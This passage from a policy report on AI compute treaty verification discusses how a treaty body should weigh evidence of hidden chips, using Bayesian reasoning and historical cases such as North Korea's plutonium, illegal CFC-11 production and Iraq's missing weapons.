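A disagreement between the machines doesn't prove that the operator is at fault, because the rival state's machine may have caused it, perhaps on purpose. A disagreement blocks the result, so a spy could use deliberate errors as a signal, each leaking one bit of information about the operator's secrets. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on how many such faults they will tolerate.

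### Telling faults from cheating

Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If it ran one million checks a day and innocent faults caused a mismatch in one check per million, it would raise an average of one false alarm a day, or about 365 a year. As with automatic triggers for inspections, false alarms could far outnumber genuine ones.

The agreement would collapse within days if the two sides treated every alarm as a violation, but dismissing every alarm as a glitch would be just as bad, because a state could then pass off cheating as a fault. Cankaya assumes that a state will cheat only if it expects to stay undetected, so being able to blame a fault removes much of the deterrent. The two sides therefore need to test the system before they rely on it, to learn which faults are common and what causes them.

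They also need an agreed procedure for responding to an alarm. Cankaya wants the operator to reveal more at each stage, until the procedure ends in a verdict of either technical error or malice, but does not specify the stages. Cankaya calls the meaning of "investigation" partly a political question, leaves it out of scope, and asks readers what the designers could learn from inspections of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

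Analysts could borrow steps from chemical practice to investigate a mismatch. They could first repeat the check on the same data, since a momentary error in the checking machine is unlikely to happen twice. They could then give every machine a test job with a known answer, as a control sample. If the mismatch remained, they could demand the neighbouring records from the same chips. Finally, inspectors could seal the suspect equipment and let specialists from both sides examine it.

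The pattern of alarms would also help distinguish faults from cheating. If faults are independent and average one a day, a day with five or more should occur about once in nine months, and a day with seven or more about once in 33 years. A day with seven alarms would deserve an urgent look, but it would not prove cheating, because faults are not always independent. A bad software update could cause hundreds of innocent mismatches in an afternoon. Alarms that repeatedly involved the same model or the same night shift would be more suspicious, especially if they continued after engineers had replaced the equipment.

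Some cases may not end in a clear verdict, and the Chemical Weapons Convention does not require one. If an inspection report contains uncertainties, the OPCW's head asks the state to explain them and informs the Executive Council if they remain unresolved. A compute treaty should set a deadline for deciding between fault and intent, but it also needs a rule for cases where the evidence fits both.

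### What to do when custody breaks

Custody records often have gaps, and a forgotten signature matters much less than a broken seal. For each gap, investigators should ask whether anyone could have changed the evidence during it, whether a change could affect the conclusion, and whether they can still get a fresh sample.

Assessors can keep the evidence but give it less weight if tampering was possible but unlikely during a gap in custody, or if nobody from the treaty body saw a sample being collected. In its investigation of the attack on Douma, the OPCW (2018) distinguished environmental samples that its own team had collected in front of Syrian officials from others that it had gathered or received in a neighbouring country. A conclusion that rests on both kinds is safer than one that depends only on samples received from someone else.

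Investigators should exclude evidence if they cannot tell whether it is the original item, for example because an accuser's file no longer matches the hash the accuser sent earlier. They may still use it as a lead.

When the original source still exists, the best response is to collect fresh evidence. *Procedures for sample collection, handling, storage, transport, and analysis*, guidance from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), similarly lets investigators accept the existing analysis, retest the samples or take new ones when others have already taken samples. Investigators should then keep custody records until the samples are destroyed. Speed matters because chemicals decay, and the OPCW's scientific advisers have considered how long stored samples can give credible results. Speed also matters for chips, which do not decay but which State B could move overnight.

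The treaty body should also consider who broke the chain of custody. If State B loses records that its own operators had to keep, excluding the surviving fragments would reward it for the loss. The treaty body should admit any fragment it can authenticate in another way and treat the loss as a breach of the duty to keep records. If State A's intelligence service broke the chain, State A should bear the consequences, because it chose how to handle the evidence.

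Suppose the contractor in the invented case also filmed the server room in March, and State A's intelligence service held the video for two months without recording who had access to it. Investigators should give the video little weight, even if its date looks right, because anyone who can edit a video can usually edit its date too. They could ask the contractor for the phone and check whether it still holds the original. During an inspection, they could also compare the room with details in the video that would be hard to invent, such as the position of a pillar or the numbers on the racks.

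## Combining the evidence and writing the decision

The treaty body now knows the weaknesses of each piece of evidence against State B, but it still has to judge how likely a breach is from all the evidence together. Intuition is unreliable here because people can easily overrate an alarm that usually works or count the same information twice.

### Bayes' rule in the invented case

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the correct way to update a belief in the light of new evidence. In its odds form it needs only one multiplication:

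odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 2% is the same as odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if the breach happened than if it did not. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds.

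Every input in this calculation is an assumption. Suppose State A found the building by screening thermal images of 1,000 large undeclared buildings, and that 20 of them (2%) contain illegal clusters of chips. The screening correctly flags 90% of those 20, or 18 buildings. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, or 49 buildings. Of the 67 flagged buildings, only 18, or about 27%, are in breach.

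The alarm's likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. Suppose the shipping record has a ratio of 10, the contractor's account has a ratio of 5, and the three items are independent.

| Evidence | Assumed likelihood ratio | Odds of a breach | Probability of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Thermal alarm | 18 | 18 to 49 | 27% |
| Shipping record | 10 | 180 to 49 | 79% |
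| Contractor's account | 5 | 900 to 49 | 95% |

State A's "high confidence" gets a ratio of 1, because State A has not explained it.

People often misread the alarm's 90% detection rate as a 90% chance that the building is in breach. They make the same mistake with software meant to recognise AI-written text. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives an example in which a detector's positive result would be right only about 16% of the time. A detector tested on equal numbers of human and AI texts can also mislead a teacher whose students rarely use AI. Likewise, a chip monitor that performs well on an equal mix of training and inference could mislead inspectors at sites that almost never run training.

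The ratio of 10 for the shipping record is generous unless something connects the shipment to the building, such as a delivery address on the carrier's copy. If companies in State B regularly buy chips legally, State A could find a record like this whether or not the building is a data centre, and the ratio would be close to 1.

Evidence can also lower the odds. Suppose inspectors search the building with a method that finds nine out of ten hidden clusters, and they find nothing. That result has a ratio of 0.1, which would reduce the probability of a breach from 95% to 65%. If the method missed only one cluster in a hundred, the probability would fall to 16%. Combining methods that fail for different reasons is one way to get such a low miss rate. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that no single detection method would rule out underwater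 data centres, but several together would make them much harder to hide.

The 95% applies only to the charge that State B holds undeclared chips. Suppose that if State B has the chips, there is an 80% chance it used them to train a model, a 50% chance that such a run exceeded 10^24 FLOP, and a 90% chance that no exception covered a run that large. The chance of an illegal training run is then 95% × 80% × 50% × 90%, or about 34%.

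### When two sources are really one

The contractor may have seen no chips and inferred a large training run only from the shipping record. The account would then add no evidence beyond the record, so its ratio would be 1 and the probability of a breach would stay at 79%. If the contractor had also noticed unusual cooling equipment, the ratio might be 2, which would raise the probability to 88%.

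The likelihood ratios for separate items of evidence can be multiplied only if the items are independent both when the breach happened and when it did not. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science, explains that results with a shared flaw count as fewer results than they appear to be, and that adding more eventually contributes almost nothing. Genuine evidence of a breach normally agrees, so the useful test is whether an error in one item would make an error in another more likely if State B were innocent.

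A dishonest accuser would be the most serious shared source of error. Suppose there is a 1% chance that State A would fabricate the whole file against an innocent state. The combined likelihood ratio of the items then cannot exceed 100, however convincing they look, because an innocent state would face the same file at least one time in a hundred. From a starting probability of 2%, even a perfect file could raise the probability of a breach only to 67%. The treaty body can raise this limit with evidence that State A never handled, such as the carrier's own copy and new thermal images from another government.

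### The objection that the numbers are guesses

State B could fairly complain that nobody knows these inputs. Analysts can measure an alarm's error rates by testing it on known sites, but they have to estimate how often a shipping record or a contractor would implicate an innocent building. Halving all three assumed likelihood ratios would lower the final probability to 70%, and doubling them would raise it above 99%.

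The starting percentage matters just as much:

| Share of screened sites in breach | After the alarm | After the shipping record | After the contractor's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 15% | 47% |
| 2% | 27% | 79% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% | 95% | 99% |

Chip counts can narrow this range. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that, after further tracing, on the order of a million of the world's frontier AI chips would remain unaccounted for. Those chips could fill at most about 125 sites of 8,000 chips each. If analysts screened 50,000 buildings around the world, no more than 0.25% of them could be hidden sites of that size.

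The false-alarm rate can be even harder to estimate. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, proposes looking for hidden chips in electricity data. AI chips run day and night, whereas most businesses use much less power when they are closed. Among ordinary buildings with an average load above 50 kW, Parshall found a similarly steady profile in 6 of 796 measured buildings, and in about 7.5 of 492,000 in a model of the whole US building stock.

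If the rate in the measured sample applied nationally, screening would flag about 3,700 innocent buildings. Parshall estimates that 18 clusters of 128 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP within two years. Even if each cluster had its own meter and the screening caught all 18, a flagged building would have only a 0.5% chance of containing one. At the national model's rate, the chance would be about 71%. The measured buildings are not a representative sample, and the model may leave out unusual buildings, so a treaty body would need to check a random sample of real buildings before relying on either figure.

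Leaving out the base rate would usually hurt the accused, though State B might also object that it is unfair to judge its building by what happens at others. Someone who starts from even odds, because a building is either in breach or not, would reach a 95% probability of breach after the thermal alarm alone.

Governments would probably also refuse, rightly, to accept a probability as a verdict. It doesn't determine how much risk of error is acceptable. Parshall calls the choice of a detection goal "largely a political decision", since it depends on how much a cheat would gain and how heavy the penalty would be. A government could also choose its inputs to get the answer it wanted, as the dispute over the geological correction for Soviet nuclear tests suggests.

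The calculation still helps identify the source of a disagreement. Suppose an ally of State B accepts all three likelihood ratios but thinks that only 0.1% of such buildings are in breach. The ally would put the probability of a breach at 47%, and would need further independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 21 to reach 95%. A visit to the building could provide that evidence, but a fourth report based on the same shipping record could not. Investigators can agree that a visit would be more useful than another such report without agreeing on exact figures, as long as they accept that base rates matter and that repeated information counts only once.

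### North Korea's plutonium, 1992–93

In two well-documented cases, international bodies had to combine very different kinds of evidence and reached their decisions without estimating the probability of a breach. One concerned North Korea, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its inspection agreement with the IAEA into force until April 1992, nearly five years late according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997). In May 1992 North Korea declared its nuclear facilities, including a plant at Nyongbyon for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. It showed the agency less than 100 grams of plutonium and said this was all it had extracted, in a single operation in 1990.

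Inspectors sampled North Korea's plutonium and the waste left over from extracting it. Both should have been consistent with the same fuel and the same operation. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that they were like "two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). Neither sample had a matching counterpart, which suggested that North Korea had both plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown. The analysis also suggested that the plutonium had been extracted in several operations instead of one, but it could not establish whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

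The missing waste would be much easier to find than the missing plutonium, because a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, while extracting each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. In September 1992 two agency officials visited two suspected sites. They became convinced that one was unrelated to nuclear work, and the agency dropped it. The other looked like a one-storey building that held military equipment, but US satellite images taken during its construction later revealed a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. Other images showed that somebody was covering a second apparent waste site with earth, had erased the road to it and had planted trees.

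Laboratory error could have distorted the measured composition of the plutonium, and the images of the buried building could have been forged, but neither problem could have affected both kinds of evidence. The agreement between the samples and the images was therefore much stronger evidence than more samples from the same tank would have been. But because the images came from an adversary of North Korea, the agency had good reason to visit the sites before drawing conclusions about them.

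North Korea responded in a government memorandum attached to Pak's *Letter dated 21 March 1995 from the Permanent Representative* (1995). It blamed the plutonium results on the agency, which it said had used an average for damaged fuel rods that needed separate calculations. It said the waste results arose because scientists had poured solution from a 1975 experiment into the waste tank. It called the satellite photographs forgeries and said the two sites were conventional military installations that it had no duty to open.

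Both technical explanations were possible in principle. Blix confirmed that he had heard in May 1992 about a 1970s experiment that separated a few grams of plutonium. The agency could have tested the explanations against historical records and samples from the two sites. North Korea supplied some further information but refused access to the sites, and the agency considered North Korea's documents inadequate.

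The agency first asked for an informal visit, which Blix thought North Korea would find less dramatic than a formal demand. On 9 February 1993 it demanded a special inspection, a power it had never before used for an undeclared site, and attached a list of the inconsistencies. The agency's board studied the samples and photographs in a closed session and on 25 February called on North Korea to grant access. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

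The IAEA's *Resolution adopted by the Board on 1 April 1993* (1993) sets out two separate findings. The board found North Korea in non-compliance with its inspection agreement, and it found that the agency was "not able to verify" that North Korea had not diverted nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes the breach as denying access and failing to cooperate, contrary to five named articles of the agreement. The samples and images together made undeclared plutonium likely, but the board limited its findings to what it could prove and did not find that North Korea had diverted plutonium or built a weapon.

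China and Libya voted against the resolution, and Pakistan was among those that abstained, according to The Independent. On 11 May the Security Council only "invited" North Korea to meet its obligations, by 13 votes to none with China and Pakistan abstaining. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. A year later it unloaded its reactor in a way that made the fuel's history almost impossible to reconstruct, which removed another way to check its account. At the end of 2002 the agency still could not verify the 1992 declaration, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General*.

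### The return of a banned gas

CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, countries reported that they had ended production by 2010. Old foam still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to fall slowly. In 2018 they announced that emissions had risen instead. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) puts average emissions for 2014 to 2016 at about 67,000 tonnes a year, which is 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes more than the average for 2002 to 2012.

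Remote monitoring stations around the world showed that CFC-11 emissions had risen. The amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than before, and the difference between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which pointed to a source in the north. To find the country, scientists needed stations closer to the source, where they could measure plumes of polluted air just downwind of a region and work out where the gas came from. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the increase to eastern China.

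Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that emissions from eastern China had risen by 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take 4,000. That was about 60% of the global increase, but the margin of error meant the share could have been anywhere from 20% to 100%. Few parts of the world have stations that can locate emissions this way, so it was unclear where the rest came from.

The main innocent explanation was that old foam and equipment had begun to leak faster. Chipperfield and colleagues judged that unlikely to explain the increase and concluded that the extra gas from eastern China came from new production. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11, also rose there from about 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year over roughly the same period and later fell back. This supports the conclusion, but the estimates for the two gases probably share errors if they rely on the same stations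 and weather models.

Evidence from inside China was more independent. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, collected statements from Chinese companies and estimated that they had produced 10,307 to 12,165 tonnes of CFC-11 a year between 2012 and 2017, according to Dialogue Earth. Chinese officials said they were following up but could not confirm the calculations. The EIA's *Montreal Protocol must adapt fast to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs* reports that independent laboratory tests later found CFC-11 in foam samples from companies the group had investigated. The tests addressed a gap in the air measurements, which could not identify the industry responsible, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*.

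China gave its own account in *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which the UN Environment Programme circulated. Officials had destroyed illegal factories in Liaoning and Henan in July 2018 and another in Henan in May 2019. They had inspected 1,172 companies in 2018 and fined six for using CFC-11. Ten chemical producers had set up a hotline that offered rewards of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for reports of illegal activity.

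The raids proved that illegal production had taken place. But officials found only about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 at the three factories, less than 1% of the estimated annual increase in emissions from eastern China. The factories may have sold most of what they made, or officials may have missed larger producers.

The treaty's members responded in two decisions, without naming a country as the source of the emissions or finding one in breach. In November 2018, in UNEP's *Decision XXX/3*, they asked their scientific panel to explain the emissions and their technical panel to identify possible sources, and they invited governments to submit information by March 2019. A year later, in UNEP's *Decision XXXI/3*, they asked any country that learned it had exceeded its limit to explain the circumstances. They also requested better monitoring and encouraged governments to act against illegal production.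 They mentioned China's report only by its document number.

Emissions then fell quickly, by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and Chipperfield and colleagues attributed about 60% of the fall to eastern China. The timing suggests that publicity and enforcement worked, although it cannot show which mattered more. Stopping the emissions early also limited the damage, since Chipperfield and colleagues expected only a small delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

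One drawback of the quiet approach was that the members never formally decided whether China had broken its obligations. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* later said that the CFC-11 was probably produced in violation of the treaty. Incomplete reporting also continued. In UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/3*, the members noted that levels of HFC-23, another regulated gas, remained substantially higher than governments' reports would imply. Researchers now use Bayesian models to look for such gaps, but *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* stresses that they must first account for emissions from permitted sources.

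A compute treaty could use this gradual method, but with less time and less evidence, because an illegal training run can finish within days and may leave no trace abroad.

### What a decision to open an inquiry should contain

The IAEA's 1993 report on North Korea is a good model for a written decision. It sets out the inconsistencies, the agency's attempts to resolve them, the access it requested and the articles North Korea had broken. But its main text calls North Korea's explanations inadequate without describing the country's technical arguments about the fuel rods and the waste tank. It also omits how the board members voted. Without these details, a reader could not tell how strong the opposing case was.

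The following outline for a compute treaty is a proposal and does not come from any treaty text. The entries for State B, including its reply, are invented.

| Part of the decision | Entry in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Rule and charge | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents must be in declared facilities. The inquiry will examine whether one building, at stated coordinates, has contained an undeclared cluster since March. |
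| Measured claim | State A estimates that the building draws 9 to 15 MW. Moderate weight, because a factory could give the same reading. |
| Documented claim | The carrier confirms that it delivered 8,000 H100-class chips to a company in State B. Moderate weight, because nothing yet shows that they reached the building. |
| Attributed claim | A former contractor reports a large training run there in March. Some weight, since the contractor worked on site but gave no chip count. |
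| Unresolved suspicion | State A has "high confidence" that State B possesses a banned model. No weight, because State A has not explained why. |
| State B's reply | The building is a metal workshop, and the company resold the chips. State B has supplied a lease but no resale invoices. |
| Other explanations | A workshop, which electricity and production records could confirm. A resale, which invoices and serial numbers could confirm. A small legal training run, which a chip count could confirm. |
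| Dissent | One member believes that the contractor learned of the shipment from the company's papers, and therefore counts the two items as one. |
| What would close the case | Inspectors find no more than 16 H100-equivalents, and the missing chips' serial numbers turn up at declared sites or with lawful buyers. |

The entry on the charge protects State B from an inquiry whose subject keeps changing. If investigators find signs of an illegal training run while counting chips, they should ask the treaty body to extend the inquiry and give State B a chance to respond. The original decision should contain no hints of the more serious charge.

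The decision should describe in words how much weight each piece of evidence received, and give a reason for each weight. Technical staff can put their likelihood ratios in an annex, as ranges, and note which items might share an error. Readers would tend to misread a headline figure such as "95% likely" in the same way they misread an AI-text detector's score, and journalists would repeat it without the assumptions behind it. Staff should also write down their ratios before they see the state's reply, so that they have to justify any later change.

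A useful dissent identifies the step that the member rejects. The member in the example accepts the shipping record and the contractor's honesty, and disputes only whether the contractor's account is independent of the record. Investigators can check that by asking the contractor what papers the company kept on site. A vote against the inquiry with no reason given would leave them nothing to check, and might look like loyalty to an ally.

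The closing conditions matter because an accused state cannot prove that it has no hidden chips anywhere. Koopmanschap and Barten write that even sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out with full confidence". But State B can show what is in one building and where 8,000 particular chips went. The IAEA's board made a similarly limited demand of North Korea, asking for specific information and access to two places. The decision should also set a date by which the treaty body will close the case, extend it with reasons or move to a finding.

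### What more a finding needs

A finding that State B kept undeclared chips needs clear and convincing evidence. The invented file does not provide it, even if every assumption behind the 95% probability of a breach is correct. A body that made 20 findings at that probability should expect one to be against an innocent state.

An inspectors' count would do far more to settle whether there was a breach than another document would. Suppose a careful count is a thousand times as likely to show an illegal cluster when one exists as when none does. If it showed one, a government that started from a probability of 0.1% and accepted the earlier evidence would be 99.9% sure of a breach. A government that started from 10% would be surer still, but the two would have little left to disagree about.

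The written finding should cite evidence for every element of the charge, and State B should have had a chance to answer that evidence. The finding should also explain why the innocent explanations failed. For example, "inspectors found 7,900 H100s and no metalworking machinery" would be enough to reject the explanation that the building is a workshop, but "State B did not prove that the building is a workshop" would not.

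If inspectors cannot get in, the finding should separate what the treaty body has proved from what it could not verify, as the IAEA's board did in 1993. Refusing access may itself be a breach, but the treaty body should not record it as proof that the chips are there.

Finally, the finding should state how each member voted and what State B must do to return to compliance, such as declaring the building, opening it to monitoring and accounting for every chip in the shipment. The charge that State B trained a banned model in March would need a separate finding.

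## What unresolved suspicion can and cannot justify

Suppose inspectors reach State B's building in June and find a hall with cooling pipes and a far larger electricity supply than a metal workshop needs, but no chips. State B says that a tenant moved out in April, and it still cannot produce resale invoices for the 8,000 missing chips. The treaty body cannot conclude that State B kept undeclared chips, because inspectors have not counted any, but it has not cleared State B either. Several real accusations have ended similarly, and governments' responses have ranged from polite questions to war.

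### Why suspicion is a poor basis for punishment

To prove that it has no hidden chips, State B would have to open every warehouse, mine and military base, and its accusers could still suspect a site nobody had thought of. If sanctions lasted until State B removed all doubt, it could never end them, even if the company really had resold the chips.

Imposing sanctions on suspicion alone would also encourage false accusations. A state could damage a rival by claiming a suspicion it did not hold. Other members could penalise the accuser for abusing the procedure, but they would first have to prove bad faith. Governments rarely accuse each other under existing treaties, but an accusation under those treaties achieves little by itself. Governments would have a much stronger reason to accuse each other if suspicion were enough to bring sanctions.

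On the assumptions used earlier, the original file against State B implied about a 34% chance that it had carried out an illegal training run. If the treaty body punished every state that faced a similar file, about two thirds of those punished would be innocent of the charge.

Punishing on weak evidence can reduce deterrence, which depends on how much cheating raises a government's risk of punishment. To use invented numbers, if a treaty body with a strict standard of proof would punish 40% of cheats and 1% of innocent states, cheating raises the chance of punishment by 39 percentage points. A looser standard might punish 60% of cheats but also 30% of innocent states, so cheating would raise the chance by only 30 points. A loose standard could still deter better if it caught nearly every cheat.

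Some penalties, such as air strikes, are also irreversible, and others can outlast the reasons for them. The UN's trade sanctions on Iraq began in 1990 and ended only in 2003, partly because any permanent member of the Security Council could veto lifting them.

### What inspectors could not account for in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and any missile with a range above 150 km. UN inspectors destroyed a great deal but left in December 1998 with many questions open. A new UN commission, UNMOVIC, resumed inspections in November 2002 under Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA during its dispute with North Korea. In January 2003 Blix told the Council what was still missing. The text of the speech, in *More Work Remains on Iraqi Disarmament, Blix Says* (2003), includes these gaps:

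| Item | Iraq's account | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical bombs | Iraq used 19,500 between 1983 and 1988, during its war with Iran | An air force document recorded only 13,000, which left 6,500 bombs and about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent |
| Anthrax | Iraq made about 8,500 litres and destroyed it in 1991 | Little evidence of either, and an undeclared import of growth media that could produce about 5,000 litres more |
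| VX, a nerve agent | Iraq made a few tonnes of poor quality and never put it in weapons | One of Iraq's own documents indicated a higher purity, and there were signs of use in weapons |

Earlier inspectors had also failed to account for 550 munitions filled with mustard gas, mainly because Iraq had destroyed weapons on its own, according to the Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation of the war.

Blix did not present these gaps as hidden weapons. In *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) warned of the 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist." He added that they might still exist and that Iraq had to supply evidence either way. By then the inspectors had visited more than 300 sites and found no banned weapons except a small number of empty chemical munitions. The samples they had tested were consistent with Iraq's declarations.

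The suspicion was still reasonable. Iraq had produced a document to show that 15 missile warheads reached Nibai on 8 July 1991 and that it destroyed them there the next day. UNSCOM, the inspection body of the 1990s, checked aerial photographs from 9 July and saw no warheads and no sign of destruction. Iraq had also hidden its biological weapons programme until 1995. In its December 2002 declaration, it left out a table of growth media imports, and somebody had renumbered the pages.

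But even if Iraq was being honest, it would have struggled to answer. It said it had poured anthrax and chemicals into the ground more than a decade earlier, and Blix's experts doubted that anyone could still measure how much. The best remaining evidence was written records and the people who had done the work. On 12 February 2003 Iraq gave the inspectors a list of 83 people who it said had helped to destroy the chemicals. The invasion began five weeks later, before the inspectors could make much use of the list.

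On 7 March Britain, the United States and Spain proposed a final deadline. According to the text in the Iraq Inquiry, Iraq would have failed unless the Security Council concluded by 17 March that it had cooperated fully. Any permanent member could therefore have made Iraq fail by vetoing that conclusion. The Council never voted on the proposal. Also on 7 March, Blix reported faster progress and estimated that the remaining work would take months (Blix, in *Weapons Inspectors' Briefing on Iraq, UN Security Council, March 7*).

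After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The group found a few old munitions but no credible sign that production had resumed. In later years troops found several thousand more munitions, all made before 1991, which suggests that some of the gap was forgotten stock. According to the CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), Saddam Hussein had hoped to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons. The governments that suspected his intentions were therefore partly right, although they were wrong about the stockpile.

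Even with an occupying army in control of all of Iraq, the search for hidden weapons could not prove that there were none. Charles Duelfer, who led the search, told the US Senate in October 2004 that he believed no stocks remained but could not rule out that some did (RFE/RL). A treaty should therefore not require State B to prove that it has no hidden chips.

The inspectors did prove one breach before the war. Iraq's own data showed that its Al Samoud 2 missile had flown up to 183 km, and outside experts unanimously agreed in February that it could exceed the 150 km limit. Iraq began destroying the missiles under supervision on 1 March. Iraq could comply because the charge named a particular missile that it could scrap, whereas it could not hand over the 6,500 bombs demanded of it if they did not exist.

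### The case for acting before there is proof

An illegal training run could finish before the treaty body opens a case. Under the earlier assumptions, 8,000 H100s would exceed the draft treaty's ceiling in less than four days, while the accused state has five days to explain itself. The developer could then copy the finished model onto ordinary disks, which are easier to hide than a chemical stockpile because they are small and safe to move. Waiting for strong proof also rewards the states that hide evidence best, since the accused state controls most of it.

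The stakes may also be far higher. Scher and colleagues write that many experts see roughly a 10% chance that future AI causes human extinction. They argue that governments already strictly regulate much smaller risks, such as those of nuclear power. On that view, wrongly closing a few data centres would do little harm by comparison.

Other suspicions were true, but nobody could prove them in time. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspectors. In March 1980 the United States publicly suggested that the outbreak had come from a military laboratory. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Soviet doctors presented this explanation in the United States in 1988, and many American scientists found it plausible, including Matthew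 Meselson, who had helped refute the yellow rain accusation.

The American suspicion was correct. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson and a team then visited the city, interviewed relatives and mapped where the victims had been. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military compound, and farm animals had died along the same line outside the city.

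The laboratory was part of a secret new biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union had started around the time it signed the convention in 1972. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and Western governments learned its true size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. For most of that time the Soviet Union faced almost no consequences for breaking the treaty, and the programme kept growing.

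This is a strong argument against ignoring suspicion, but it does not show that the United States should have punished the Soviet Union in 1980. The following year, American officials accused Moscow over yellow rain with similar conviction, and the evidence for that accusation was later discredited. Outsiders who had only the American claims could not have told which accusation was true. Investigators largely settled the Sverdlovsk case by visiting the city and talking to families, even 13 years later, so a right to visit in 1979 would have been more useful than sanctions.

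The earlier formula can be extended to show where the two sides disagree. Here p is still the probability of a breach, but W is now the harm from attacking an innocent state. M is the harm if a banned model is finished, and q is the chance that this happens while inspectors are on their way. The expected harm is (1 − p) × W from attacking at once and p × q × M from inspecting first, so inspection is better when q is below (1 − p) × W / (p × M). If p is 34% and an attack on an innocent state does a tenth as much harm as a finished model, governments should inspect first unless q is above about 19%. If the attack does only a thousandth as much harm, the limit is about 0.2%, so almost any delay is too long.

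The calculation overstates the benefit of an attack by assuming that it would stop the project. A four-day run would often be over before a government had detected it, chosen a target and sent aircraft. The attack would then destroy the chips, and perhaps prevent the next run, but the model would survive. The speed of such runs therefore supports monitoring chips in advance more than it supports bombing them on suspicion.

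People who disagree about M can still agree to reduce q. A treaty could require the accused state to cut power to a suspected building until inspectors arrive. Thermal images could then show whether the building had gone cold. If State B complied, it would lose a few days' work. If the building stayed warm, the treaty body could use the thermal measurements to support a claim that State B had disobeyed.

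### Acting first and reviewing later

The draft AI agreement lets a state act on "credible evidence" and face a review afterwards, on the grounds that proof may come too late. *Article XII*, a closely related text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, specifies the safeguards. The acting state must publish a statement of the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The state may not use the action to seize territory or overthrow the government. Other members must not retaliate against an action that follows these rules.

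The stopping conditions are valuable because they give the accused state a way to end the attack. If State A promised to stop once inspectors had counted the chips in one building, State B could let the inspectors in.

The review is a weaker safeguard. The article does not require the acting state to publish its evidence or give it to the Council. It sets no deadline for the review, and a founding member might be able to block the review under the consensus rule. The text also permits action against states that never joined the treaty, and nothing in it would oblige those states not to retaliate. It relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training a model is one.

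Before using force, a government could send the treaty body a hash of its evidence file. It would have to produce the file afterwards, so the Council could judge what the government knew at the time rather than what it found after the attack. The treaty could also set a deadline of perhaps 30 days for the Council's review, bar that government from voting, and require compensation if the evidence was not credible. The review could not undo deaths caused by a mistaken attack, so it cannot replace a high standard of proof for using force.

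### Turning a suspicion into a duty to answer

A treaty body can treat a suspicion as grounds to ask for more evidence, rather than punishing the state or ignoring the suspicion. Each step proposed below would place little burden on an innocent state and would create a duty that State B either fulfills or breaches.

| Step | Cost to an innocent state | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|
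| Ask a specific question | A few days of officials' time | No answer by the deadline, or a false one |
| Order the state to keep records | Storage | Missing records, unless an accident explains the loss |
| Monitor declared sites more closely | Some disruption and more risk to secrets | Blocked or disabled instruments |
| Cut power to the suspected building | Several days' lost work | A building that stays warm |
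| Inspect, where the treaty allows it | Disruption and exposure of secrets | Refusal or delay without an agreed excuse |

A refusal of access is much easier to prove than a secret training run, because the treaty body would not need to know what was inside the site. It would have its own dated request, the rule that required an answer, and the inspectors' record of what happened at the gate.

Refusing inspectors is a breach only if the treaty clearly requires the state to admit them. States also have legitimate secrets, and State B might refuse access to the hall because it adjoins a weapons laboratory. Chemical weapons inspectors handle this through "managed access", in which the state may cover equipment or restrict a visit but must make every reasonable effort to answer the concern in another way. State B could wall off the laboratory or let inspectors see only the rooms with large power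 cables, but a flat refusal would still be a breach.

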